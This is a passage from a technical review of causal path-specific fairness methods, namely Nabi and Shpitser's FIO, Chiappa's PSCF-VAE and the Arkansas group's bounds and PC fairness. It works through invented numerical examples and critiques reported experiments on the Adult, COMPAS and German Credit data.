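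They also criticise Zhang and colleagues for leaving new cases unmodified. This criticism is weak because the method changes only the decision's table. The applicants' other attributes keep their actual distribution, so a classifier that learned the new table exactly would also satisfy the constraint for new applicants.

Nabi and Shpitser also tested FIO on the Adult data. They judged the direct path from sex to income unfair, along with every path that goes first from sex to marital status. They counted paths that run only through education, occupation, working hours and type of employer as fair. Their graph has hidden confounders, but the effect passes the recanting-district test. They used a logistic regression for income and linear regressions for the other variables. In such a model, the effect on the odds-ratio scale is the exponential of the sum of coefficient products that gives a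 path-specific effect in a linear model. The odds ratio compares the odds of a high income under two conditions and equals 1 if there is no effect.

Without a constraint, the effect was 3.16, so a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if her sex and marital status were as they would be for a man. FIO held the effect between 0.95 and 1.05, but accuracy on test data fell from 82% to 72%. Removing sex from the inputs did not reduce accuracy, but it did not remove the unfair effect either. An accuracy of 72% is poor, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset have a low income and predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate. The averaging probably explains much of the drop, because the constrained model predicted income only from sex and baseline variables such as age and nationality, while the unconstrained model used all the variables.

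A second test supports this explanation. The task was to predict reoffending without a direct effect of race, using records of American defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. Estimating this effect required constraining only the outcome model, so under FIO's rule the prediction could use every input. The constraint again kept the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, down from 1.3, and accuracy fell only from 67.8% to 66.4%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% when race was left out instead. However, the unfair effect was also much smaller than in the Adult data, so there was less to correct.

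### What the constraint depends on

FIO works only if the effect is identified and there is a formula for estimating it. If a hidden confounder prevents this, Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the confounder or a stand-in for it. If that isn't possible, they suggest constraining a larger effect that is identified and includes the unfair paths. This limits the unfair effect only if the added paths do not work in the opposite direction, since the two effects could otherwise cancel. Their last suggestion is to use bounds, which then existed only for special cases. Zhang and colleagues at Arkansas later developed them further.

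The constraint also depends on an accurate estimate of the effect. In a simulation with a true direct effect of 3.01, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately fitted an outcome model of the wrong form and required the estimated effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted parameters met this condition, but a more robust estimator, which remains valid when the outcome model is wrong, gave an effect of 3.07. The constraint had changed the estimate without removing the effect. Choosing the outcome model that predicts best, as is usual in machine learning, is therefore risky unless the effect estimate does not rely on that model.

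These demands make simple equations more practical. In a linear model without interactions, setting the direct effect to zero means dropping S from the regression. In more complicated models, the effect is a nonlinear function of many parameters, and the software may stop at a poor local solution.

### Recovering the lost information

The formula chosen for the effect determines which models FIO constrains and therefore which inputs it must average over. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) explain that constraining more models keeps the fair world closer to the data but leaves less information about each new person.

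That paper extends FIO from predictions to sequences of decisions, such as whether a child-protection hotline should send a caseworker. It constrains only the models for the sensitive attribute S and the mediators M, because the decision-maker does not control what happens to the families afterwards. The decision rule then averages over S and M or replaces a person's actual values with random draws from the constrained models. Nabi and colleagues present a theorem that the unfair effects remain zero under any decision rule. This cannot hold for a rule that copies S, because S then has a direct effect of 1 on the decision under any model of S and M. The protection comes from withholding the person's actual values from the rule. In a simulation, the average outcome was 6.1 under the best fair rule, 7.2 under the best unrestricted rule and 4.8 under the decisions in the data.

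The same three researchers addressed the averaging in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019). They add the new cases to the training data as records with a missing outcome, fit everything together and predict the missing outcomes from all the inputs, so they must retrain the model whenever a new case arrives. They also change the fitting in two ways.

The first turns the unfair effect into a single parameter. For the direct effect, they write the outcome model as

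E(Y | S, M, C) = f(S, M, C) − f̄(S) + w₀ + w₁S

where f̄(S) is the average of f when the baseline variables have their usual distribution and the mediator has the distribution it has under S = 0. Averaging the whole equation in this way cancels the first two terms and leaves w₀ + w₁S, so the direct effect is w₁. Setting w₁ to zero removes it, and f can still contain interactions. The method works for other path-specific effects too, provided that the direct path is among the unfair ones. The second change, the hybrid likelihood, gives each person in the data an adjustable weight, so that the distribution of the baseline variables can also help to meet the constraint.

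They compared the versions on simulated data with 5,000 records, a fifth of them without an outcome.

| Method | Remaining direct effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Original FIO | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Effect as a single parameter | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| Hybrid likelihood | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Both changes | 0.00 | 1.57 |

The single parameter makes the computation easier but hardly improves the predictions, because that version still averages over the constrained variables. The hybrid likelihood removes nearly all of the extra error. These results come from one simple simulated model, and Nabi and colleagues call the combination of both changes somewhat heuristic. They still prefer their approach to Chiappa's, whose assumptions about latent variables they consider hard to verify.

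A later version no longer needs a constrained likelihood. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, show how to obtain the best fair predictor by correcting the best unconstrained one, which any learning method can supply. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, apply this to path-specific effects. When squared error measures accuracy, the correction is

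fair prediction = original prediction − Θ × D / σ²

Θ is the unfair effect in the original predictor. D measures how much changing the prediction for people with a given record would change that effect, and σ² is the average of D². The correction uses a person's actual inputs and requires no averaging, because the distribution of those inputs does not change.

An invented example shows how the correction affects different applicants. Half of the applicants for a job are men, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women have a degree. The path through the degree is fair. The original predictor gives men 10 points more than women with the same qualification, so Θ = 10. For women, D is −1/0.5 = −2. For men, D is 1/0.5 times the share of women with the same qualification divided by the share of men with it, which is 2 × 0.4/0.8 = 1 with a degree and 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6 without. The average of D² across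 all applicants is 6.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | D | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | −2 | +3.3 |
| Men with a degree | 40% | 1 | −1.7 |
| Men without a degree | 10% | 6 | −10.0 |

The correction is largest for men without a degree. They are rare, so changing their predictions adds little to the total error, but they have a large weight in the direct effect, which uses the women's distribution of qualifications. After the correction, men with a degree still receive 5 points more than women with one, and men without a degree receive 3.3 points less than women without one. The direct effect is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3.3 ≈ 0, yet the predictor still treats men and women with the same qualification differently. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that such corrections fall most heavily on some groups, and they suggest that constraints within groups may sometimes be more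 suitable.

Nabi and Benkeser's simulations also qualify the earlier advice about robust estimators. When the outcome model was wrong, a correction based on the simple formula still removed the unfair effect from the predictions in large samples. A correction based on inverse probability weighting, which does not use the outcome model, failed because it estimates the effect in the true outcomes, whereas the correction has to cancel the effect in the predictor that people will use. Their method still requires a known graph without hidden confounders, and they tested it only on simulated data.

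## Latent inference-projection: Chiappa's method, 2018 to 2019

Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam, of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a way to remove unfair effects without constraining a model's parameters. Their method, path-specific counterfactual fairness (PSCF), first learns how the data arose, including the discrimination. To make a decision about a person, it then corrects the parts of their record that the sensitive attribute influenced along unfair paths. This procedure, which they called latent inference-projection, infers the person's latent variables and generates a corrected record from them. The latent variables stand for everything about the person that the recorded causes leave out. They described a first version in a 2018 preprint, and Chiappa published a revised version with different experiments in 2019.

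### Three methods applied to the same employees

An invented linear model shows how the method works. A company predicts its employees' bonuses, in hundreds of dollars. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, M is a manager's rating, L is the number of projects an employee completes, and Y is the bonus:

M = 1 + 2A + e_m

L = A + 0.5M + e_l

Y = A + M + 2L

Managers rate men 2 points higher than women for the same work, and the company adds 1 to every man's bonus. The paths that start with A → M and the direct path A → Y are therefore unfair. Men also complete one more project than women because they choose longer hours, and the company considers this influence, A → L, fair. Managers give people an extra half a project for each rating point. The noise terms e_m and e_l cover everything else that affects ratings and projects.

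Ben has a rating of 4 and has completed 5 projects, so the uncorrected prediction is 1 + 4 + 10 = 15. With women as the baseline, PSCF follows Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction, but changes Ben's sex only where its influence is unfair:

1. Infer his noise terms. e_m = 4 − 3 = 1, and e_l = 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.
2. Rebuild his rating as if he were a woman: M = 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Rebuild his number of projects. A stays at 1 in this equation because A → L is fair, but the rating is the corrected one: L = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
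4. Predict the bonus with A set to 0 on the direct path: Y = 0 + 2 + 8 = 10.

The third step is easy to overlook. Sex affects the number of projects fairly through working hours, but Ben's inflated rating also brought him one extra project. If the company only dropped the direct term and kept his actual record, its prediction of 14 would still include 4 of the 5 unfair points.

FIO, Nabi and Shpitser's parameter-constraint method, would give Ben a bonus of 4. This assumes, as Chiappa does, that FIO learns the true model except for the two unfair coefficients, which it sets to zero. FIO then averages over ratings and projects, so it uses the same expected values for every man, 1.5 projects and a rating of 1, and predicts 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. Women receive 2, and the difference is the fair effect of working hours.

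The constraint of Kilbertus and colleagues sets the direct coefficient to zero and changes the coefficient of M from 1 to −1, which cancels the influence of the rating on the number of projects. The prediction becomes 2L − M, which is 6 for Ben. Substituting the equation for L gives 2(A + e_l), which does not contain the rating.

Two of Ben's colleagues show what each method ignores.

| Employee | Rating | Projects | Uncorrected | PSCF | FIO | Kilbertus constraint |
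|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Carl | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dan | 6 | 6 | 19 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

FIO does not distinguish between the three men. The Kilbertus constraint separates Carl from the others but gives Ben and Dan the same bonus, because they differ only in the noise behind their ratings. Adding a constant of 2 would make its average match PSCF's, but Ben and Dan would still get the same bonus. PSCF keeps all the differences between the men.

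In a linear model, PSCF amounts to subtracting the path-specific effect, here 5, from every man's ordinary prediction. Rebuilding the record matters more when causes interact, because the reduction can then differ from man to man. If the bonus were the rating multiplied by the number of projects, the same correction would reduce Ben's bonus from 20 to 8 and Carl's from 4 to 0.

Chiappa's comparison somewhat favours PSCF. She acknowledges that FIO can satisfy its constraint without setting those two coefficients to zero, and the later versions of FIO by Nabi and colleagues also use a person's actual record. Her stronger argument is that averaging over M alone would not be enough, even if FIO constrained only the equation for M. The recorded L still reflects the unfair influence on M, so one must correct L or average over it as well.

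PSCF leaves predictions for the baseline group unchanged in principle. With men as the baseline, the company would raise women's bonuses by 5 instead of cutting men's. The choice of baseline is disputed. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) points out that Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent variant has no baseline. That variant requires only that the attribute have no influence along the unfair paths.

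The question about Ben conditions on his rating, which his sex affected, so it has the pattern of the w graph and cannot be answered from the data alone. The linear equations give it a single answer only because exactly one value of e_m fits his rating and the model assumes that he would have kept that value as a woman.

### Noise estimates that depend on the attribute

The correction is only as good as the equations. Suppose the company has two offices. In one, which employs a fifth of the staff, managers give men 4 extra rating points, and in the other they treat men and women alike. With C = 1 for the biased office, ratings follow M = 1 + 4AC + e_m. An analyst who doesn't know this fits an equation in which sex and office each add a fixed amount. If half of the staff in each office are men, the best fit is

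M = 0.6 + 0.8A + 2C + noise

Among employees whose true noise is zero, a man in the biased office has a rating of 5, but the equation predicts 3.4, so the analyst attributes 1.6 points to his personal qualities. A woman in the same office has a rating of 1, but the equation predicts 2.6, so her estimated noise is −1.6. In the other office, the estimates are −0.4 for men and 0.4 for women. The estimated noise therefore includes part of the managers' bias.

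The correction then carries the bias into the new record. It takes 0.8 points from every man's rating, which is right on average but wrong for each man. The man in the biased office drops from 5 to 4.2, although he would have had a 1 as a woman, and men in the other office lose 0.8 points although they never had an advantage.

Chiappa and Gillam demonstrated the same problem in a simulation where the true equation for M had a nonlinear term that the fitted model lacked. Their estimates of the noise had visibly different distributions for the two values of A. To address this, they split the noise into two parts, using a latent variable H_m to rebuild the record and discarding the remainder. Training pushes the inferred values of H_m toward the same distribution in both groups.

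Assuming that H_m is independent of the attribute does not make its inferred values independent of it. When Chiappa and Gillam fitted the split model without further encouraging independence, the inferred values of H_m had almost the same distributions as the original noise estimates and still differed between the groups. The assumption describes how H_m arises if the model is correct. The inferred values also depend on the observed data, so if the model is wrong, they can carry information about the attribute. Chiappa and Gillam note that Kusner and colleagues, who also infer latent variables, do not enforce independence of the inferred values.

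### PSCF-VAE

Real data rarely follow linear equations, so Chiappa and Gillam replaced the equations with neural networks. This version, called PSCF-VAE in the 2019 paper, is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network infers latent variables from a record and a decoder network generates a record from them. For the graph in the bonus example, with other background attributes C, it works as follows.

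1. Introduce one latent variable for each variable that needs correcting, here H_m for M and H_l for L. Each may consist of several numbers. A variable that lies on no unfair path needs none.
2. Train a decoder for each variable. The decoder for M receives A, C and H_m, and the one for L receives A, C, M and H_l. For a category such as occupation, the decoder gives the probability of each possible value. For a number such as working hours, it gives the mean of a normal distribution.
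3. Train an encoder at the same time. The exact distribution of the latent variables given a record is generally too hard to compute, so the encoder produces an approximation q, a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the record. The outcome Y is not among its inputs because Y is unknown for a new applicant.
4. Add a penalty for any difference between the groups in the distribution of the inferred latent variables.
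5. For a new person, draw many sets of latent variables from the encoder. For each set, generate M with A at baseline, then L with the person's actual A and the new M, then a prediction of Y with A at baseline on the direct path. The average of these predictions is the result. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, and Chiappa used 500 draws for each person in 2019.

Steps 2 and 3 use variational inference. Let V be the observed variables and H the latent ones. The networks learn by maximising

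average of log p(V, H) − average of log q(H)

where both averages are over latent variables drawn from the encoder. This quantity is never larger than the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data, and it comes closer as the encoder's approximation improves. Maximising it therefore improves both networks together. Kusner and colleagues instead infer the latent variables first and then train a separate predictor on them. Chiappa suggests that joint training could be preferable, but does not compare the two.

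The penalty in step 4 is β times the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a measure of how much two samples differ. It relies on a similarity score between two points, which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD = average similarity within group a + average similarity within group a′ − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If all women had one latent value and all men had another far away, the MMD would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If everyone had the same value, it would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Chiappa also tried an adversary, a network that predicts the sensitive attribute from the latent variables, with similar but less stable results. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also adds an MMD penalty to a variational autoencoder to make a latent variable independent of the sensitive attribute.

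The best value of the weight β lies between two extremes, and there is no formula for finding it. If β is zero, the latent variables may carry the attribute's unfair influence into the corrected record. If β is very large, training can satisfy the penalty by making the latent variables uninformative. The decoder then generates M and L almost independently of the person's own values, and averaging over many draws discards much the same information as FIO does.

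PSCF-VAE still requires someone to supply the causal graph. Chiappa and Gillam suggested in 2018 that latent variables could help where a hidden confounder prevents identification, but their experiments did not test whether latent variables can take the place of identification.

The method also has to model every variable it corrects, which is easier for a table with a few columns than for an image. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers had validated path-specific methods only on tabular data. Their method, for medical images such as chest X-rays, avoids generating counterfactual images. One network alters each image slightly, and a second is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the altered image and the true diagnosis. They prove that the direct effect is zero if the image contains no information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis reveals.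 *SPARC* treats all influence through the diagnosis as fair, so it covers a narrower range of questions than Chiappa's method.

### The 2018 experiments

Chiappa and Gillam first tested how much information is lost when a record passes through latent variables and back. They altered the Berkeley admissions data so that the university directly favoured men over women, then trained on 3,500 applicants and tested on 1,026. A model that used both department and sex predicted 71.6% of the decisions correctly. The target for their method was 67.9%, the accuracy of a model that used only the fair path through department choice, and the method reached 67.1%.

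The shortfall of 0.8 points corresponds to about eight applicants, so the loss was small. But this was an easy case, because only the direct path was unfair and department choice needed no correction. The experiment included a latent variable for department choice only to measure the loss. Because the added bias affected both sexes, the experiment also averaged over the two instead of using one as the baseline. The result shows that the encoder and decoder preserved most of the information about a single variable with six values. It does not test whether the method can separate fair from unfair influence within a variable.

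The Adult income data had that problem. Chiappa and Gillam divided the paths into fair and unfair as Nabi and Shpitser had, but left out the hidden confounders in their graph, one of which links marital status and income. Education, occupation, type of employer and working hours also needed correction, because marital status can affect them.

They trained without the penalty for 5,000 steps and then with β = 1,000. The table gives accuracy on the test data at four points. The last column shows how much the latent variable for marital status differed between the sexes.

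| Training steps | Actual records | Both sexes corrected | Only women corrected | MMD for marital status × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 82.8% | 610.9 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 6.7 |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.9% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 3.2 |

The first 3,000 steps with the penalty removed about 99% of the measured difference between the sexes and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The last 5,000 steps lowered accuracy by more than five points without reducing the difference further, and for education the difference increased. Accuracy on the actual records also fell, so the model itself had become worse. Chiappa and Gillam compare the final accuracy to that of a "dummy classifier". They could not tell whether the simpler latent variables were a necessary result of making the groups alike or a weakness of this penalty.

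Correcting the men's records was unnecessary because men were the baseline. It replaced their actual attributes with generated ones and usually lowered accuracy. A company could avoid this loss by leaving the men's records uncorrected, but it would then be using generated data for women and actual data for men.

### The 2019 experiments on Adult

The 2019 paper leaves out the Berkeley test and uses a different design for Adult. Chiappa replaced the earlier mixture of two-dimensional distributions for each latent variable with a single ten-dimensional distribution, and trained for 20,000 steps with values of β between 0 and 10,000. She corrected both sexes again and reran FIO on the same data.

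The benchmark is again to guess a low income for everyone. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* gives the share of people with a low income as 76.07%. The test set is a random third of the data, so this guess should be right for about 76% of it.

| Method | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Actual records, no correction | 82.7% |
| PSCF-VAE, β = 0 | 81.2% |
| PSCF-VAE, β = 5,000 | about 78% |
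| Low income predicted for everyone | about 76% |
| FIO, almost no constraint | 73.8% |
| FIO, strict constraint | 73.4% |
| PSCF-VAE, β = 10,000 | 73.4% |

Chiappa considered 78% the accuracy of a fair model, because at β = 5,000 the latent variables had similar distributions for women and men. The uncorrected model beats the constant guess by 6.6 points, and the corrected model beats it by about 2. The correction therefore lowers accuracy by under five points, but that is more than two thirds of the model's advantage over the constant guess. At β = 10,000, the constant guess is more accurate than the corrected model.

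The FIO results support Chiappa's criticism of averaging, because nearly all of the accuracy loss occurred before FIO removed any unfair effect. In her model the unfair effect, measured as an odds ratio, was 3.64 without a constraint, so requiring it to be below 3.7 does not reduce it. Yet accuracy under that limit was already down to 73.8%. Tightening the limit to 1.05 lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points.

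Averaging cannot explain all of the lost accuracy, because a well-fitted classifier should still reach at least 76% with less information by always predicting a low income. The rest of the loss probably occurs because this version of FIO treats marital status, occupation and other categorical variables as numbers with linear relationships. PSCF-VAE used neural networks and treated these variables as categories, so the comparison also reflects the quality of the models.

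A later comparison by Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, reversed the ranking. They applied FIO's limit on the average effect to a neural network that used all of a person's actual attributes. It reached 81.2% accuracy on Adult, against 83.2% for an unconstrained network and 73.4% for PSCF. The limit therefore reduced accuracy by only 2 points once averaging over attributes was unnecessary. Their figure for PSCF is less informative, because they used 5 draws per person instead of Chiappa's 500, and because she had obtained close to 81% with penalty weights in the range they searched, 0 to 2.

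Accuracy is a questionable measure here because it compares predictions with people's actual incomes. A corrected prediction for a woman estimates the income she would have had if her sex had not affected it unfairly. If that income is above $50,000 and her actual income is below, a correct counterfactual prediction counts as an error. Accuracy can therefore drop because the correction removed the unfair effect or because it lost useful information, and the test results are not enough to tell which happened.

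This matters particularly for Adult, where almost all women fall below the threshold. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that an ordinary logistic regression correctly classifies 92.7% of the women and 85% of people overall. The study also reconstructed the dataset with exact incomes and moved the threshold. Making a classifier satisfy two common statistical standards of fairness reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Those standards differ from Chiappa's, but the finding suggests that the loss of accuracy measured at one threshold shouldn't be assumed to hold in general.

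### German Credit and a miscoded attribute

Both papers also use the German Credit dataset, which classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The unfair paths are the direct effect of sex and the effect through savings, housing and checking account status. Credit amount and repayment period need no correction.

In the 2018 preprint, accuracy with corrected records was 73.7% after 2,000 training steps and 76.0% after both 4,000 and 8,000. In the 2019 paper it was 76.0% for every value of β, the same as with the actual records. Chiappa and Gillam concluded from their results that a mismatch between model and data was not a problem here, unlike in Adult.

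The numbers are too coarse to show much. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) lists 700 of the applicants as good risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. On a test set of 300 people, 76% accuracy means about 18 more correct predictions than approving everyone.

A more serious problem is that the dataset does not record sex. It has one variable for sex and marital status combined, in which single men share a code with women who are not single. The repository describes the coding information in the widely used version as severely wrong and states that sex cannot be recovered. It released the corrected version in November 2019, four months after Chiappa's paper appeared, so she could not have consulted it. Still, the attribute in her experiment was not sex, so the unchanged accuracy does not show how much accuracy would be lost by removing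 an effect of sex on credit decisions. The same applies to the 76.0% that Chikahara and colleagues report for PSCF on this dataset.

### Similar histograms and remaining unfairness

Neither paper measures how much unfair effect remained in the corrected predictions. For the Adult dataset, Chiappa drew histograms of the latent variables for women and men and judged by eye when they were similar enough. Only two dimensions of the latent variable for marital status and one dimension of the latent variable for education differed between women and men to begin with. The true unfair effect in these data is unknown, so the judgement could not be checked against it.

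Similar histograms are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the company with two offices, suppose the biased office employs half of the staff instead of a fifth. The best additive fit is then M = 2A + 2C + noise. For employees whose true noise is zero, the estimates are 1 for men and −1 for women in the biased office, and −1 for men and 1 for women in the other office. Across the company, half of the men and half of the women have each value, so the two histograms are identical and the MMD is zero.

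The correction nevertheless subtracts 2 points from every man. Men in the biased office keep half of their unfair advantage of 4 points, and men in the other office lose 2 points even though they had no unfair advantage. A flexible neural network could learn the difference between the offices, but the same error can occur with any pattern it misses. Comparing women and men within each office would reveal the problem here, but Chiappa's penalty and histograms compare them only across the whole dataset.

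A simulation avoids this difficulty because the researchers know the true equations. Chikahara and colleagues simulated hiring for a physically demanding job, with sex, qualifications, number of children and physical strength as inputs. The direct path from sex to the decision and the path through the number of children were unfair. They trained on 5,000 simulated applicants and tested on 1,000. PSCF left large differences in treatment between applicants with different attributes. PSCF did achieve fairness for individuals in another simulation, where the data met the method's assumptions as Chikahara and colleagues understand them.

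They attribute the failure to noise that multiplies an applicant's qualifications rather than adding to them, and argue that PSCF requires additive noise. This is true of the linear version, but a neural network that receives both qualifications and a latent variable can in principle represent their product. In the simulation, being a man also changes the number of children by exactly one, whatever the noise, so subtracting one would have corrected that variable. The formula in their appendix suggests another possible cause. It draws each applicant's latent variable from the general distribution, whereas Chiappa infers it from the applicant's own record. If the experiment followed the formula, it omitted the abduction step, and its result is weak evidence against PSCF-VAE as Chiappa designed it.

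## Bounds on unidentified effects: Wu and colleagues, 2018 to 2019

Chiappa's method gives each person a single corrected prediction, even when the data are compatible with many. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu of the University of Arkansas instead computed bounds, the lowest and highest values that an effect could have, without guessing the form of the equations. If even the most extreme possible effect is small, the decision is fair whichever model is true. But the interval may be too wide to show whether the decision is fair. The group first published separate bounds for the kite graph and for counterfactual fairness, both for Markovian models. At the end of 2019 they added a general method that also allows hidden confounders.

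### Indirect discrimination in the kite graph

In the earlier example of the mathematics course and the entrance test, S is the sensitive attribute, W the course, A the test score and Y admission. Because W is a witness variable, the effect of the unfair path S → W → A → Y depends on an unknown share, that of applicants who would take the course under s1 but not under s0. In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, found a way around this. They replace everything that depends on the unknown share with its most extreme value. For the example, the highest possible admission rate with the unfair path changed is

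Σ P(W = w | s0) × max P(Y = 1 | W = w, A = a)

where the sum runs over w and the maximum over a. The university admits at most 30% of applicants without the course and at most 90% of those with it. Under s0, 60% of applicants do not take the course and 40% do, so the upper bound is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 90% = 54%. Using the lowest rates, 10% and 20%, gives a lower bound of 14%. The baseline admission rate is 38.8%, so the effect lies between −24.8 and 15.2 points.

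These bounds are valid but loose, since the exact range in this example was −5.4 to 3.6 points. The upper bound is calculated as if everyone scored high on the test, although in the data only 80% of those with the course and 20% of those without it do. The bounds also don't take into account that 70% of applicants in the data take the course under s1.

Zhang and colleagues applied their bounds to the Adult income data. They had previously treated only marital status as having an unfair influence, and that effect was identified. Replacing marital status with any of five other attributes creates a kite graph.

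| Attribute judged unfair | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −11.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Occupation | −6.9 | 3.9 |
| Working hours | −2.7 | 7.2 |
| Type of employer | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Relationship | −8.6 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 5 points, they conclude there is no indirect discrimination through occupation, type of employer or relationship. For occupation and relationship, the intervals support this conclusion only for discrimination against women, because the lower bounds allow an effect of more than 5 points in the other direction. Education and working hours remain undecided.

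The bounds also improve the removal of discrimination. The group's earlier method deleted arrows into the decision until no witness variable was left, which removed the path. The new method keeps the arrows and requires the upper bound on the effect to stay below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that this never distorts the data more than deleting arrows does, because the solution with deleted arrows also satisfies the new constraint. When they treated education as unfair in the Adult data, the distortion, measured by a chi-squared statistic, fell from 14,990 to 11,060.

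### Counterfactual fairness for people with a known profile

In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) turned to the standard of Kusner and colleagues, which counts every path from the sensitive attribute as unfair. They ask how likely people with a known profile would be to receive a favourable decision if their attribute were different. They show that in a Markovian model this probability is unidentified exactly when the profile includes a variable that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision. The problem is the same as in the w graph, because the profile records the variable's actual value but not the value it would have had if the attribute were different.

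Their bounds use the most and least favourable values these variables could have had. For example, women in arts departments at Plečko and Bareinboim's invented university have a 10% chance of admission. As men, they would have had a chance of either 10% or 80%, depending on which department they would have chosen, so the effect of sex is between 0 and 70 percentage points.

Again, the calculation leaves out a known fact: the application rates imply that, had these women been men, their average chance would be at least 38%. The effect is therefore at least 28 points. With a threshold of 5 points, the exact interval shows that the university fails the standard, which the wider interval leaves undecided.

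Wu, Zhang and Wu tested their bounds on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true effects. The bounds contained the true effect in all four groups, each made up of people with the same profile. Three intervals lay entirely above the 5-point threshold, which showed a violation in those groups. The fourth ran from −8.2 to 14.7 points and was inconclusive, although the true effect of −3.8 was within the threshold.

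### Correcting a classifier with the bounds

The same paper uses the bounds to correct the output of any classifier:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way. Call its output Ŷ.
2. For each combination of Ŷ and the classifier's inputs, introduce an unknown probability that the final decision Ỹ is favourable.
3. Choose these probabilities to minimise the expected number of errors, while keeping the bounds on the effect within the threshold τ for every profile.

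In his dissertation, *Achieving Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wu (2020) shows that this is a linear program. The final decision can involve chance, so two people with identical records may receive different decisions.

Loose bounds make the correction severe. If the profile includes every attribute that sex influences, then among people who are alike in everything else, such as age, the constraint allows the most favoured man's chance of a favourable decision to exceed the least favoured woman's by at most τ. With τ at 5 percentage points, a man with a doctorate could have at most a 5-point advantage over a woman who left school early, so the classifier can make little use of education.

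Wu, Zhang and Wu compared their correction with two strategies that Kusner and colleagues had proposed. The first uses only attributes that sex does not influence. The second assumes additive noise, estimates it and predicts from the estimates. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Method | Largest true effect, simulated data | Accuracy, simulated data | Accuracy, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
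| No correction | 100 points | 60.4% | 77.2% |
| Only attributes that sex does not influence | 0 | 56.6% | 66.9% |
| Additive noise | 100 | 59.7% | 73.9% |
| Correction with bounds | 5 | 62.5% | 69.5% |

The additive model's failure supports using bounds, since a wrong assumption about the equations left one group with the largest possible effect. On the simulated data, the corrected classifier was more accurate than the uncorrected one, probably because logistic regression adds up separate influences, while the correction can set a different rate for each combination of inputs.

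The accuracy reported on the Adult dataset is puzzlingly low. Predicting a low income for everyone is perfectly fair by this criterion and is right about 76% of the time in the standard dataset, so the linear program should have found a solution at least that accurate. Either the version Wu and colleagues used had a different share of low incomes, or the program missed a better solution. They also report 65,123 records, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted 48,842. The difference of 16,281 is exactly the size of the dataset's standard test file, so Wu and colleagues probably included those records twice.

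### PC fairness

With Hanghang Tong of the University of Illinois, the group then combined path-specific and counterfactual effects in a single definition. Take people who share the facts o, and let π be the set of unfair paths. Along π, the sensitive attribute changes from s0 to s1, and along all other paths it stays at s0. Wu and colleagues define the path-specific counterfactual effect as

PCE = P(Y = 1 with s1 along π and s0 elsewhere | o) − P(Y = 1 with s0 everywhere | o)

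A decision satisfies PC fairness if this effect is zero, and τ-PC fairness if the effect's absolute value is at most τ. The facts o can include the sensitive attribute, any other attributes and the decision. Different choices of facts and paths give most earlier causal definitions of fairness.

| Earlier definition | Facts known about the people | Paths that change |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | None | All |
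| Direct discrimination | None, or only the sensitive attribute | The direct path |
| Indirect discrimination | None, or only the sensitive attribute | Paths through attributes whose use cannot be justified |
| Direct discrimination against an individual | The full profile | The direct path |
| Direct discrimination against a group | All direct causes of the decision except the sensitive attribute | The direct path |
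| Counterfactual fairness | The full profile | All |
| Counterfactual error rate | The sensitive attribute and the outcome | The direct path or the indirect paths |

The definition also covers indirect discrimination against an individual, which Wu and colleagues say nobody had studied. For example, a rejected applicant might ask whether she was denied a loan because of her postcode. Chiappa's standard covers single individuals, while PC fairness also applies to any subgroup. Wu and colleagues object that Chiappa's method does not solve the identification problem.

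The conditional path-specific effect, an earlier notion from Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, also applies only to people about whom certain facts are known. It assumes that these facts do not conflict with the imagined change, as when researchers study the effect of smoking among people of a given age. PC fairness allows a conflict, so it can be applied to applicants who did not take a course even if some of them would have taken it under the other value of S.

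### The linear program

Wu and colleagues compute the bounds by extending Balke and Pearl's method with response-function variables, which specify for each person how a variable's value depends on its causes. Their simulations use the graph from the mathematics example, with a direct arrow S → Y added and all four variables binary. They treat the direct path and S → W → A → Y as unfair and W → Y as fair.

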